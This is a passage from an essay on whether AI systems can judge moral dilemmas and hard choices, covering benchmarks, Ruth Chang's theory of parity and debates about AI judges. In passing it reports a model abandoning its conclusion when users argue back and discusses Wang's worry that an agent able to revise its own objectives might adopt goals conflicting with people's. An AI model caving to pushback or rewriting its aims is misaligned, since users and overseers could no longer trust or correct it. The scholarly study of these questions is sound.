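Wording effects also cast doubt on some claims about what models value. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' judgments. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) report that newer versions of ChatGPT are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. They used two dilemmas in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, either by diverting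 it towards one person or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Their prompts required a yes-or-no answer, so the trend may partly reflect that answer format.

### How steady are human experts?

Such effects also influence professional philosophers. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers, other academics and members of the public pairs of dilemmas, including the two about the trolley, in different orders. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just read about pushing the man. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also influenced which general principles they later said they accepted.

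In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers showed these effects because they answered too quickly. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but the effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

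Ethics consultants, who advise hospitals on disputed cases, also disagree with one another. In 1993 Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking asked American consultants about hypothetical patients in a persistent vegetative state, and their recommendations on life-prolonging treatment varied considerably. Some of this variation may reflect reasonable disagreement about the value of such a life. But a family usually meets only one consultant or committee and cannot know what another would have recommended. The variation also matters for systems such as METHAD, which learned from ethicists' answers and might have learned different ones from another panel.

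As with judges, these results lower the standard for an AI system but don't show that models meet it. In the experiment by Cheung and colleagues, people's answers stayed fairly steady when "yes" and "no" were swapped, but the models' answers did not. The philosophers' judgments were affected by the order of the cases. A model and an expert who make different mistakes might catch some of each other's, provided the expert forms a view before reading the model's answer.

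### Listing considerations and weighing them

A good answer to a dilemma should raise the right considerations and explain how they relate to one another, whichever option it favors. *MoReBench* (2025) is designed to measure this. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote about 23 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios and weighted each one from −3 to +3. One criterion might be whether the answer mentions a particular person's interests. Another AI model then checked which criteria each tested model's reasoning met.

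On average, the models' reasoning met 81 percent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, 53 percent of those on identifying relevant considerations, and 48 percent of those on how competing considerations fit together. The last group comes closest to measuring how well models weigh considerations against each other. Models that did well in mathematics or programming did not do noticeably better on these criteria.

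*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that these scores make models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed what a good answer should contain, while the models had only written an answer, and nobody includes every relevant point in one answer. When Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task, the lists from three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 84 to 89 percent of the points on the philosophers' lists.

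They also argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this rule and a second model review the changes. This altered 44 percent of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first result seems sound and is useful to anyone who wants help noticing things. The second is less convincing, because more general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A test that barely separates the two is probably a poor measure of difficult judgment. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of scoring cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

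Unless people do the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 percent is above or below the human level. MoReBench includes a small comparison of this kind. Experts were asked to write strong answers to 30 of the scenarios, and other experts were asked to write strong answers that reached the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is a perfect score. Good philosophers therefore missed many of the points that other philosophers considered important, although their answers were only about 500 words long. The benchmark can distinguish a careful argument from a careless one, but the near-identical scores show that it doesn't determine which of two careful arguments should win.

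### When a model's own principles conflict

AI companies write down how their models should behave, in documents often called model specifications. Like statutes and professional codes, these documents contain principles that can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts by taking pairs from a list of 3,307 values and having AI models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model can do as the user asks or protect the company from a bad decision.

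Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. An AI grader scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against it) to 6 (strongly for it). Disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2, well above the 1.5 threshold for serious disagreement. Most of the models diverged widely on more than 70,000 requests.

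Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which had trained them to follow the same published specification. All five broke or arguably broke it on 1.1 percent of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1 percent of the requests where they disagreed sharply with one another. In some of these cases the specification itself was at fault, because it required models both to assume that users mean well and to avoid giving help that could be dangerous. These instructions conflict when a request might come from either a researcher or a criminal, and the document did not rank them.

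Using models to check the answers did not solve the problem, because three models that judged compliance agreed with each other only 68 to 77 percent of the time. One request asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because of the omissions. Lawyers could disagree in the same way about a statute that required teaching to be "factual".

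Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to provoke conflicts between principles, so their results do not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The results do suggest that models from different suppliers favor different values. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Gemini models favored emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favored efficiency. A hospital that chooses a model for its price may therefore also be choosing which principles the model favors when they conflict.

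### Advice that people rate highly

Readers often prefer a model's moral advice to an expert's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in a *New York Times* column. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

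This shows that GPT-4o writes advice people find persuasive, but not that the advice is good. People facing a real dilemma often can't reliably recognise good advice, which is why they write to an ethicist. GPT-4o was also one of the four models Cheung and colleagues tested, so it might have given an equally thoughtful reply on the other side if asked the opposite question.

Style probably explains part of people's preference for GPT-4's moral explanations. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral explanations without knowing their source, and the participants rated GPT-4's higher than those written by humans. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes much of this result to the language of the answers. The human answers were also not a strong comparison,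 since university students had written them.

Ratings are still worth something. Advice that people find unclear or insulting is unlikely to help them, and a panel of experienced ethicists can spot a missing consideration or a misused principle. The mistake is to treat a high rating as proof that the model has struck the right balance. (How such advice influences the people who read it is a separate matter.)

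### A patient who refuses in the mornings

Research on AI in hospital ethics has mostly asked experts to assess a model's answers. Mitsuyama and colleagues describe a study by Balas and others in which six ethicists judged GPT-4's responses to eight complex cases and found its reasoning limited where context and nuance mattered. The study used few cases and a model that is now old, and it did not show whether a hospital ethics consultant would have done better. In publishing ethics, *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* compared Gemini and DeepSeek with expert advice to journal editors on authorship disputes, and found that both models could identify most of the ethical issues. Hospital ethics consultants must also talk to the patient, the family and the staff.

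An invented case shows the limits of the different kinds of help. A 71-year-old woman in an English hospital has an infected foot that antibiotics no longer control, and the surgeons recommend amputating her leg below the knee. The infection also causes delirium, a confusion that comes and goes. On most mornings she can describe the operation and refuses it, because she remembers how her brother lived after losing a leg. By evening she thinks she is in a hotel, and she sometimes agrees to the operation if a nurse mentions it. The surgeons estimate her chance of surviving the year at 75 percent if they operate now, 65 percent if they wait three days and 20 percent if they never operate.

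English law settles part of this. An adult with the mental capacity to decide may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. She has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If the patient clearly meets this test in the mornings, the doctors must respect her refusal. But one psychiatrist might think she is weighing the information, while another thinks that fear about her brother prevents her from doing so. If she lacks capacity, the doctors or a court must decide what is in her best interests, taking her wishes into account.

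An AI system could search the nursing notes for the hours when she was lucid and check whether any of her drugs make delirium worse. It could suggest a smaller operation, or propose asking her on a clear morning what she would want if the confusion did not lift. It could also find *Re C* (1994), in which the High Court upheld the right of a man with schizophrenia to refuse amputation of a gangrenous leg, and *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), in which a judge declined to authorise an amputation for a man who lacked capacity and fiercely opposed it. The staff can check each of these against the notes, a pharmacist's advice or the judgments.

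A model might also identify what the team has missed. The doctors are testing her refusals much more strictly than her agreement, although she agrees only when she is most confused. Nobody has asked what happened to her brother, or whether she would feel differently about an artificial leg and care at home. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that models are quite good at this. In the cases where they compared the lists in detail, 50 points that appeared only in the models' lists concerned respect for dignity, compared with 4 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists.

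Waiting three days gives her a better chance of making the decision herself but lowers her chance of survival by ten percentage points. If the doubt about her capacity remains, someone has to decide whether raising her chance of survival from 20 to 75 percent justifies removing her leg when she has refused on almost every clear morning. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* that a patient's autonomy often takes precedence when principles of medical ethics conflict. That ranking helps less than usual here because the dispute is about whether her refusal is autonomous at all.

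A model could write a respectable opinion for or against the amputation. If it advised against operating, the team might take this for respect for the patient's wishes, but omission bias, the tendency to favor inaction, would produce the same advice. The team could test this by describing a patient who asks for the amputation on mornings when she is lucid and refuses it only when confused. If the model still advised against operating, that would show it gave little weight to what the patient wanted.

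## Do some choices have no best answer for a machine to find?

The doctors treating the woman with the infected foot could learn every medical fact about her and still not know whether to operate, perhaps because neither option is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang has long argued that some choices are like this. If she is right, a more capable AI system would not find the best answer in these cases, because there isn't one. Some philosophers conclude that people must make such choices themselves.

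### The small-improvement test

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) considers choices where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. This category is narrower than the legal idea of a hard case, which also covers vague wording and gaps in the law.

In her main example, you choose between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both and neither tastes better. To find out whether they are equally good, you add whipped cream to the pie, which makes it taste better. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been exactly equal, the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. But you might still find that neither tastes better, in which case the plain pie and the sorbet were not equal.

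The argument has five steps, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

Every step must compare the options in the same respect, such as taste. Otherwise the improvement might be irrelevant. For example, tucking a dollar bill under a pie doesn't make it taste better.

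The same test works for the child with leukaemia. Suppose a judge finds neither treatment nor refusal better when the chance of a cure is 40 percent. If the two were exactly equal, the judge would have to order treatment at 41 percent. Few judges would think one percentage point settled the matter, though a rise to 90 percent probably would settle it.

### From "not equal" to "on a par"

The five steps show only which relations do not hold. Before offering her own explanation, Chang considers several others, including that one option is better and we don't know which. She replies that you are the authority on what tastes good to you, so there is no hidden fact about the desserts for you to discover. The same goes for a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. Where people lack this authority, she argues, they can still be sure enough to act. Someone walking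 to work can be sure enough that the kitchen light is off without going back to check, and someone choosing a career can be just as sure that neither option is better.

Another explanation is that the options share no unit of measurement. Chang answers that this doesn't make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's life.

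The options might also be impossible to compare. Chang argues that reason could not then guide the choice, yet people often choose careers rationally and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take a particular one. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that someone can rationally choose a pear over a banana simply because she wants the pear, even if the two cannot be compared. Chang objects that if this desire matters, it should have counted in the original comparison, and if it doesn't, introducing it changes the question. Chang's argument assumes that reason applies to hard choices, which existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre denied.

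Chang concludes that the options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they are very different in kind but roughly as good overall. They differ in value, but the difference favours neither.

| Relation between A and B | Does the difference favour one? | Is the difference zero? | Response, according to Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes | No | Choose A |
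| Equally good | No | Yes | Pick either, by coin if you like |
| On a par | No | No | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | – | Select one without guidance from reason |

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang points out that her rivals all assume that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only ways for comparable things to relate. She also argues that very different things are comparable. As Laitinen and Sahlgren recount in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, this argument starts with an imaginary composer, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Michelangelo. If Talentlessi improved a little at a time, he would eventually be as good as Mozart. Chang thinks no single small improvement could make the comparison with Michelangelo impossible, so Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps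 and Chains*, replies that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap.

That dispute matters less for AI than for philosophy, because neither option is best whether they are on a par or incomparable. The more serious objection is that one of them is best after all.

### A best answer that nobody can know

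Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, defends the epistemic view that either one option is better or the two are equal, but we cannot find out which. On this view, people who rely on the small-improvement test mistake "I cannot tell that A is better" for "A is not better". Suppose refusing treatment is worth 72 points and accepting it 70, but nobody can detect a difference of less than 5. Raising the value of treatment to 71 would change nobody's judgment, even though refusal is better both before and after the change.

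Chang anticipates this and suggests making the improvement bigger, with more cream and some cinnamon, until the pie is definitely better than before. That may not be enough. Two slices of pie are easy to compare because they are alike, but people may make larger errors when they compare pie with sorbet. An improvement big enough to notice between two pies could still be too small to notice when comparing the pie with the sorbet.

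Chang's appeal to personal authority is also much weaker in court. You may have the final say on how dessert tastes to you, but no judge or parent has that authority over whether more chemotherapy would be better for a child. She extends her conclusion from cases where ignorance seems impossible to others that look similar, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl object to the argument on the grounds that every comparative in ordinary language follows the same rule: if each of two things can be compared with itself in some respect, one of them is at least as good as the other in that respect. If so, the steps about pie and sorbet cannot all be true. In *In defense of value incomparability*, Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reject one set of Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's arguments, which starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. John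 Broome defends another possibility, that "better" is vague. Some churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and some are less impressive, and for those in between there may be no definite answer.

Wang (2025) reports in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that most philosophers who work on these questions accept that some choices are hard even with full information, and calls the epistemic view a minority position. That is some evidence for Chang's side, though not for parity in particular. Even if the epistemic view is right, AI might not help. If no inquirer could resolve the ignorance, a machine couldn't either. If the ignorance comes only from human limits, a machine might find the better option, but people would struggle to check it, as with Dworkin's right answers.

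### What commitment adds

Chang thinks a person can create a new reason when the existing ones don't settle a choice. She distinguishes reasons we find in the world from reasons we create through our own will. Suppose a career in law offers security, a career in philosophy offers intellectual excitement, and the two are on a par. Someone who puts her will behind the excitement makes it a stronger reason than it was, and she may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Chang calls this commitment. Unlike a promise, it doesn't require another person, and whoever makes it can withdraw it a moment later.

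Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, compares ordinary decisions to detective work and hard choices to authorship. Kozlovski concedes that an algorithm that chose for us would be easy to build, but argues that using it would mean giving up the power to shape who we are. In the Cherwell interview, Chang similarly says that someone who follows well-meaning parents' advice on everything may never choose irrationally, but becomes the person the parents wanted.

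*An internalist approach to hard choices* (Wang, 2024) offers a rival to the theory of commitment. It starts from the view that all reasons depend on desires, so resolving a hard choice by deliberation means coming to desire one option more.

Chang's own account leaves more room for delegation than these comparisons suggest, because she accepts that nobody is rationally required to commit. She thinks it is just as rational to drift, for example by going to law school because it is the easiest path or will please one's parents. Accepting an AI system's recommendation could presumably be another way of drifting. She told Cherwell that drifting "would be a shame", and many people would agree about their own careers. But this is advice about how to live well, and it doesn't show that someone who lets a machine choose has made a mistake.

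### Goodman's hard limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bryce Goodman (2021) uses parity to argue that there are limits to what AI can do. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that scores each result with a single number. Given any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger, so the formula cannot represent parity.

Treating parity as a tie doesn't help. Let $f$ be the score. If $f(A) = f(B)$ and $f(A^+) > f(A)$, then $f(A^+) > f(B)$, so the machine must rank the improved pie above the sorbet, which the third step denies. Goodman concludes that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". He also doubts that a machine could avoid the problem by learning people's values from their behaviour. If Alice picks the pie, an observer cannot tell whether she thinks it is better or has just picked one of two desserts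 that are on a par. The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) raise a related doubt, questioning whether models that maximise a single quantity can ever capture human decision-making.

Goodman's practical example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and is meant to be fair to both sexes. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men would do the job well. An algorithm that recommended exactly those people would give good candidates the same chance whatever their sex. But it would recommend women more often than men, which violates another common definition of fairness. Goodman argues that such definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one, which an AI system can then apply.

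The mathematical point is sound, but it applies only to a single score. A system could use several sets of weights and rank two options only when all of them agree. It could also pick an option without representing how good the options are, as a coin toss does. A machine can therefore still produce a decision when options are on a par, so Goodman's claim must be that it cannot commit to one.

The example also proves less than he suggests, because two definitions of fairness can conflict without being on a par. An employer might have a good reason to prefer one of them for a particular job, and a legislature might already have chosen one.

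### Wang's Resolution Problem

Wang agrees that current AI agents cannot deal with hard choices, but thinks Chang and Goodman argue for this badly. Neither specifies which kind of AI they mean or discusses LLMs (Goodman published before ChatGPT appeared). They don't explain why a machine that chooses for us must recognise hard choices, even though people have long let ordinary software make decisions without doing so. They also define hard choices in terms of reasons, and Wang holds that no known AI system responds to reasons. For example, a self-driving car may always slow down for pedestrians, as a careful driver would, without understanding why.

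Wang also complains that they propose nothing constructive, which seems unfair to Chang, who suggests that a machine should stop at a hard choice and wait for a person. The comparison with ordinary software isn't decisive either, because a bank's old lending formula may have contained the same hidden value judgments for years without anyone objecting. Wang accepts that the problem predates AI, but thinks it matters more now because AI systems have wider uses and less supervision.

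Wang distinguishes recognising hard choices from resolving them, and current agents fail at both. In Wang's example, Sartre's student has to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he knew exactly what each choice would achieve, he might have no preference. Wang says he must form one through deliberation to resolve the choice, which changes what he cares about.

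An AI agent can easily select one of the options by drawing a random number or applying a fixed set of weights. Wang calls this arbitrary picking, because the agent has not reconsidered its aims. The Resolution Problem, according to Wang, is that no known technology lets an agent revise its own objectives as people revise theirs. Some experimental systems adjust their own reward functions, but people design the adjustment process for their own purposes.

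Wang offers the claim about technology as expert opinion and admits that it is hard to prove such a thing does not exist. A bigger problem is that the freedom Wang describes suits Sartre's student much better than it suits a judge. The student answers to nobody for his values, but a judge is bound by statutes and higher courts, and litigants would be alarmed to learn that their judge had remade those values mid-case. If judges can properly decide hard cases while serving purposes set by others, it is unclear why an AI system's lack of independence should by itself disqualify it.

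Wang also doubts that people should give AI agents this power even if they could. An agent that can revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours. It would need only limited freedom to resolve a hard choice, but limited freedom may be difficult to distinguish from full freedom. Its decisions would become harder to explain, since the objectives behind them could change. People may also want to reserve some trade-offs between values for themselves, however capable the machine is.

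On the other side, Wang sees a case for giving AI the power to resolve hard choices where people cannot step in and picking at random is inappropriate. A random choice also weakens the link between an agent and what it does. AI agents would have to resolve hard choices to be accountable for them, though most philosophers doubt they could ever be accountable. Wang does not decide whether AI should have this power. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes welcome when a machine's choice leaves nobody responsible.

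### Does the argument reach language models?

An LLM asked about the amputation can describe the choice as hard, list what each option has in its favour, and answer that neither is better. Chang told Cherwell that current AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to the other, and so force a ranking. This seems too strong as a description of LLMs. Developers train them with objective functions, but those functions score text, not amputation against waiting.

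Wang accepts that the argument about objective functions may not apply directly to LLMs, but thinks this is because LLMs make no choices at all. On this view, a model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona predicts what a decision-maker might write, and does not itself want seafood or good architecture. Wang may be right, but that does not make an LLM safer to rely on. A hospital that always acted on the model's answer would be delegating the decision, whether or not the model had chosen anything.

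Describing a choice as hard is also far from resolving it. One model that Suttle and Lillis tested usually abandoned its conclusion when a user argued back. A person who gave in that easily would not seem to have committed to anything.

Queloz (2025) makes an argument that applies better to LLMs. In many subjects the truths form a system, so a model that has learned some of them can work out others. Where values conflict, the truths may not form such a system, which would leave a model with less to build on. Queloz concludes that we can rely less on LLMs to deliberate for us and that human agency must play a larger part. This is a reason to expect poor performance in hard cases, but it doesn't prove that a model cannot do well, and better models could weaken the argument.

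### Would a lottery be fairer?

If neither option is better, a coin toss might seem the honest way to choose. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, and notes that random choice is quick, takes little effort and is perhaps fairer. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot facing a hard choice might treat both options as good enough and pick one at random.

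Chang disagrees in *Human in the Loop!*, holding that parity between options never makes it permissible to toss a coin between them, whereas equality, uncertainty and incomparability do. This is hard to reconcile with her acceptance of drifting, since following the path of least resistance is hardly more thoughtful than tossing a coin. Her claim also doesn't cover external reasons for tossing a coin, such as saving time. A hospital that adopted a lottery because it treated patients fairly would be relying on such a reason.

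The fairness argument for a lottery is strongest when several people have similar claims to something only one of them can have. If two patients need the last ventilator, a draw gives each an equal chance. But the chemotherapy case involves only one child, and a coin toss would not share anything out among the child, parents and doctors. It would also leave the family with no reasons to examine or appeal against. A University of Oxford essay applies Chang's theory to decisions about other people, including children's treatment. It argues for deliberating and choosing actively because this acknowledges the values at stake.

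That is a good argument for giving reasons, but the outcome in court can already depend on who happens to hear the case, as it did for asylum seekers in Miami. For the people affected, this may be no fairer than a coin toss, and the role of chance is harder to see.

### Committing on behalf of someone else

Chang developed her account mainly for people choosing how to live. The commitments she describes are private acts of will that a person can abandon at any time. It is not obvious how a judge's commitment could give the parents of a sick child a reason to accept the ruling. The judge's legal authority binds them, and it does not depend on any inner commitment.

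Kozlovski extends the idea to companies and societies, which can also decide what they stand for. This seems more promising for public decisions, but a society commits itself through votes, statutes and precedents. Unlike a private commitment, a precedent comes with reasons and also applies to the next family. In a hard case, the court is then doing something close to what Hart described, making law within limits.

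Laitinen and Sahlgren stress that such acts depend on who performs them. Only the chair can run a meeting, and nobody else can make its decisions in advance. They argue that robots lack this kind of authority, and doubt that the engineers who program them have it. An engineer who sets a medical system to favour longer life influences the outcome, but nobody has authorised that engineer to make that choice for patients.

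But a body that does have authority can commit in advance and let a machine apply the result, as the transplant network does with its weights for lungs. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that a programmed commitment produces new hard choices later. Suppose a court decides that a 40 percent chance of cure justifies painful chemotherapy. The next child may have a 35 percent chance with a milder drug. The earlier decision doesn't settle that case, so someone with authority would have to consider it.

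Parity therefore falls well short of justifying Goodman's conclusion that delegating some hard choices to AI would be "unconscionable". If two options really are on a par, a machine's better predictions are no reason to let it choose between them, because there is no best option to predict. But the machine could not choose the worse option either, since neither is worse. The danger is in treating options as on a par when one is clearly better, or in leaving nobody with the authority to explain the choice and answer for it.

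The argument is strongest for choices about one's own life, where it counts against decisions by other people as much as decisions by machines. If the options for the woman with the infected foot are on a par, her own commitment matters most. Her steady refusal on mornings when her mind is clear looks more like such a commitment than anything a doctor, a judge or an AI system could supply. Unless she lacked the capacity to decide, a doctor who overrode her refusal would take the choice from her just as a machine would.

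## Must a person decide even if a machine would decide better?

A patient who can decide for herself may choose simply because the life is hers. Judges and officials, however, decide for other people, who may reasonably ask why they should accept a worse decision just because a human made it. Some lawyers think a court should use a machine if it really would decide better, by whatever measure those people prefer. Others think the court would still owe the person affected something that only another person can give, such as accountability for the result.

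### The case for judging by results

The American law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposed a test that ignores how a machine reaches its decisions. Ten ordinary judges and an AI system write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. If the panel finds the system's opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's, Volokh would let the system decide cases. The standard is the average of the judges it would replace, so a candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

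Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. The system would first draft opinions for judges to check. If judges kept adopting the drafts, he sees little reason to continue the checks, just as a law firm stops reviewing an associate's work after making the associate a partner. Businesses could also agree to AI arbitration long before anyone had to accept an AI judge.

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues against AI judges but acknowledges how badly courts serve people now. He cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. The practical attraction of AI judges is that many of these litigants would otherwise wait years for a decision.

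Cass Sunstein adds an argument from noise, the unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. As Tasioulas recounts it, an algorithm treats an asylum seeker the same way on Monday as on Wednesday, whatever it decided in the previous five cases. That is true of a fixed formula such as the lung-allocation score, but language models may answer the same legal question differently when asked again. Tasioulas also objects that variation isn't always noise. A judge who departs from a rule to prevent an injustice may be responding to a good reason that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

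The most general argument for delegation comes from the American law professors Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls it the Better Decision Argument. It starts from the fact that people already make many of the important choices when they design a system, so the dispute is about when people should be involved. The usual complaints about machines then become complaints about bad decisions. If a system is biased, the remedy is a less biased decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. A system may treat a claimant like a number, but many officials do too. On this argument, people have a right to the better decision rather than to a human one, and the only limits on machines are technical.

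Huq made an exception for morally charged decisions in 2020, when no machine could write a passable judicial opinion. Language models now can, so Cox doubts that the exception still holds.

In easy cases the Better Decision Argument seems right. If a program checks filing dates more accurately than clerks do, and someone will correct a mistake when the party points it out, the party seems to lose nothing. Hard cases require a standard for "better", and Volokh's standard is persuasion. He knows that lawyers often praise arguments that don't convince them, so he requires the panel to be truly convinced. But a fluent system might convince one panel that a restriction on advertising is lawful and another that it is not, passing the test both times. In a tougher test, each expert would read the system's best opinion for each side and judge whether the system chose the right one. The experts would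 probably split, as the judges did in *Riggs*.

### Reasons that caused the decision

Tasioulas bases his case against AI judges on the rule of law. He adopts Lon Fuller's narrow version, partly because it is the one AI judges are most likely to satisfy. It requires laws to be general, public, clear and reasonably stable, among other things, and officials to act in line with them. Tasioulas thinks these requirements exist mainly to respect people's capacity to reason about what to do. Someone who knows the law can take it into account before acting, and a judge's reasons later show whether the court applied that same law.

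He thinks current machine learning may fail to provide such reasons in several ways. The company that built the system may keep its workings secret, or nobody may understand them. If there is an explanation, only engineers may be able to follow it, or it may be the wrong kind. In one experiment, a system trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. The legal tool Lex Machina apparently predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court that decided cases this way might usually reach the expected result, but nobody should lose a patent because of who represented them.

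A language model can write a proper legal justification for any result. But Tasioulas argues that a justification written afterwards is "fool's gold" if something else caused the decision.

Volokh imagines one AI judge programmed with the rules of law and another that generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If the second produced opinions that fit the law better, he would choose it, because "rule-following is as rule-following does". He adds that human judges often can't tell why they believed one witness and not another, and offer explanations they hope will persuade. Klerman and Spamann's experiment gives him some support, since many judges avoided the damages cap without mentioning it.

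Tasioulas answers that people can interpret one another better than they can interpret an algorithm, because they share a human nature. A more practical answer, which Volokh should accept by his own standards, is that reasons that did not cause a decision are a poor guide to the next one. If a system labelled a husky "wolf" because of the snow in the picture, it will probably mislabel the next husky in snow, however good its written explanation about ears and muzzles. The fault will eventually show in the results, but perhaps only after many people have relied on the explanation.

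Tasioulas means his argument to cover every case, though it matters much less in easy ones. When a program compares a filing date with a deadline, anyone can read the reasons for its result, and he allows that old-fashioned rule-based systems might meet his demand for explanation. The argument does not apply to using AI for search or prediction, but it counts against decision support in which a judge picks a result and then has an AI system write the reasons. This separates the reasons from the decision in the way Tasioulas objects to.

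### A judge who tosses a coin

Cox argues that this demand for true reasons gives human judges no advantage, even if they are honest and understand their own minds. The problem is normative uncertainty, or not knowing what one ought to do even when one knows the facts.

Cox invents a lawsuit to show this. A driverless car is speeding out of control towards a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into it and forces it to swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist called Primo, who sues. The conventional view of the law is that acting to save the public is a complete defence. A rival view is that the defence fails when the defendant has used someone's body as a mere means of saving others. The judge thinks the two views are equally likely to be correct. Under either view, the answer is clear and the opposite ruling would be a serious wrong.

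The judge has no more reason to rule one way than the other, so Cox thinks it would be rational to toss a coin. Suppose the coin favours Turner. The judge could write an opinion that gives only the conventional view, or could add that a coin decided the case. Adding this would be self-defeating, because a ruling that rests on a coin toss is wrong on both views. The judge is certain of very little but can avoid a ruling that is bound to be wrong, so a rational judge publishes the conventional reasons without mentioning the coin.

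Exact ties are rare, but Cox thinks the same thing happens when a judge leans towards one view and weighs the risk of error in a more sophisticated way. If so, conscientious judges give their least complete explanations in hard cases, where litigants most need them.

Cox's argument depends on the assumption that candour would make the ruling wrong. Judges sometimes admit that a question is close, and a legal system could value this honesty more than an appearance of certainty. Cox accepts that judges make such admissions but thinks they have a drawback. The omission is also less serious than the one in the husky example, because the judge's published reasons are a real legal argument, which Primo can attack on appeal, and the judge thinks there is an even chance that they are correct. Still, Cox seems to have shown that incomplete explanation can't by itself disqualify a machine from deciding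 hard cases. This conclusion is about delegating decisions to a machine and gives no reason to avoid AI support.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Judges can be made to answer for their rulings, even if they secretly decided by tossing a coin. Tasioulas treats this answerability as a separate value. A human judge commits to following the law, to deciding in line with it, and to the ruling as what the law requires. Current AI systems, he argues, cannot consider whether to make any of these commitments, so they cannot take responsibility for a decision. For this reason, even people who expect to lose may want their day in court. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would herself prefer an algorithm, reported that offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge, although they knew the human might make more mistakes.

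One objection is that people can answer for what a system does because they choose the system, its training data and the cases it handles. Tasioulas agrees that they can, but thinks this is a different kind of responsibility. A minister can defend a benefits system as a whole without knowing anything about one claimant's debt, but the claimant wants an answer from somebody who considered her case and stands behind the result.

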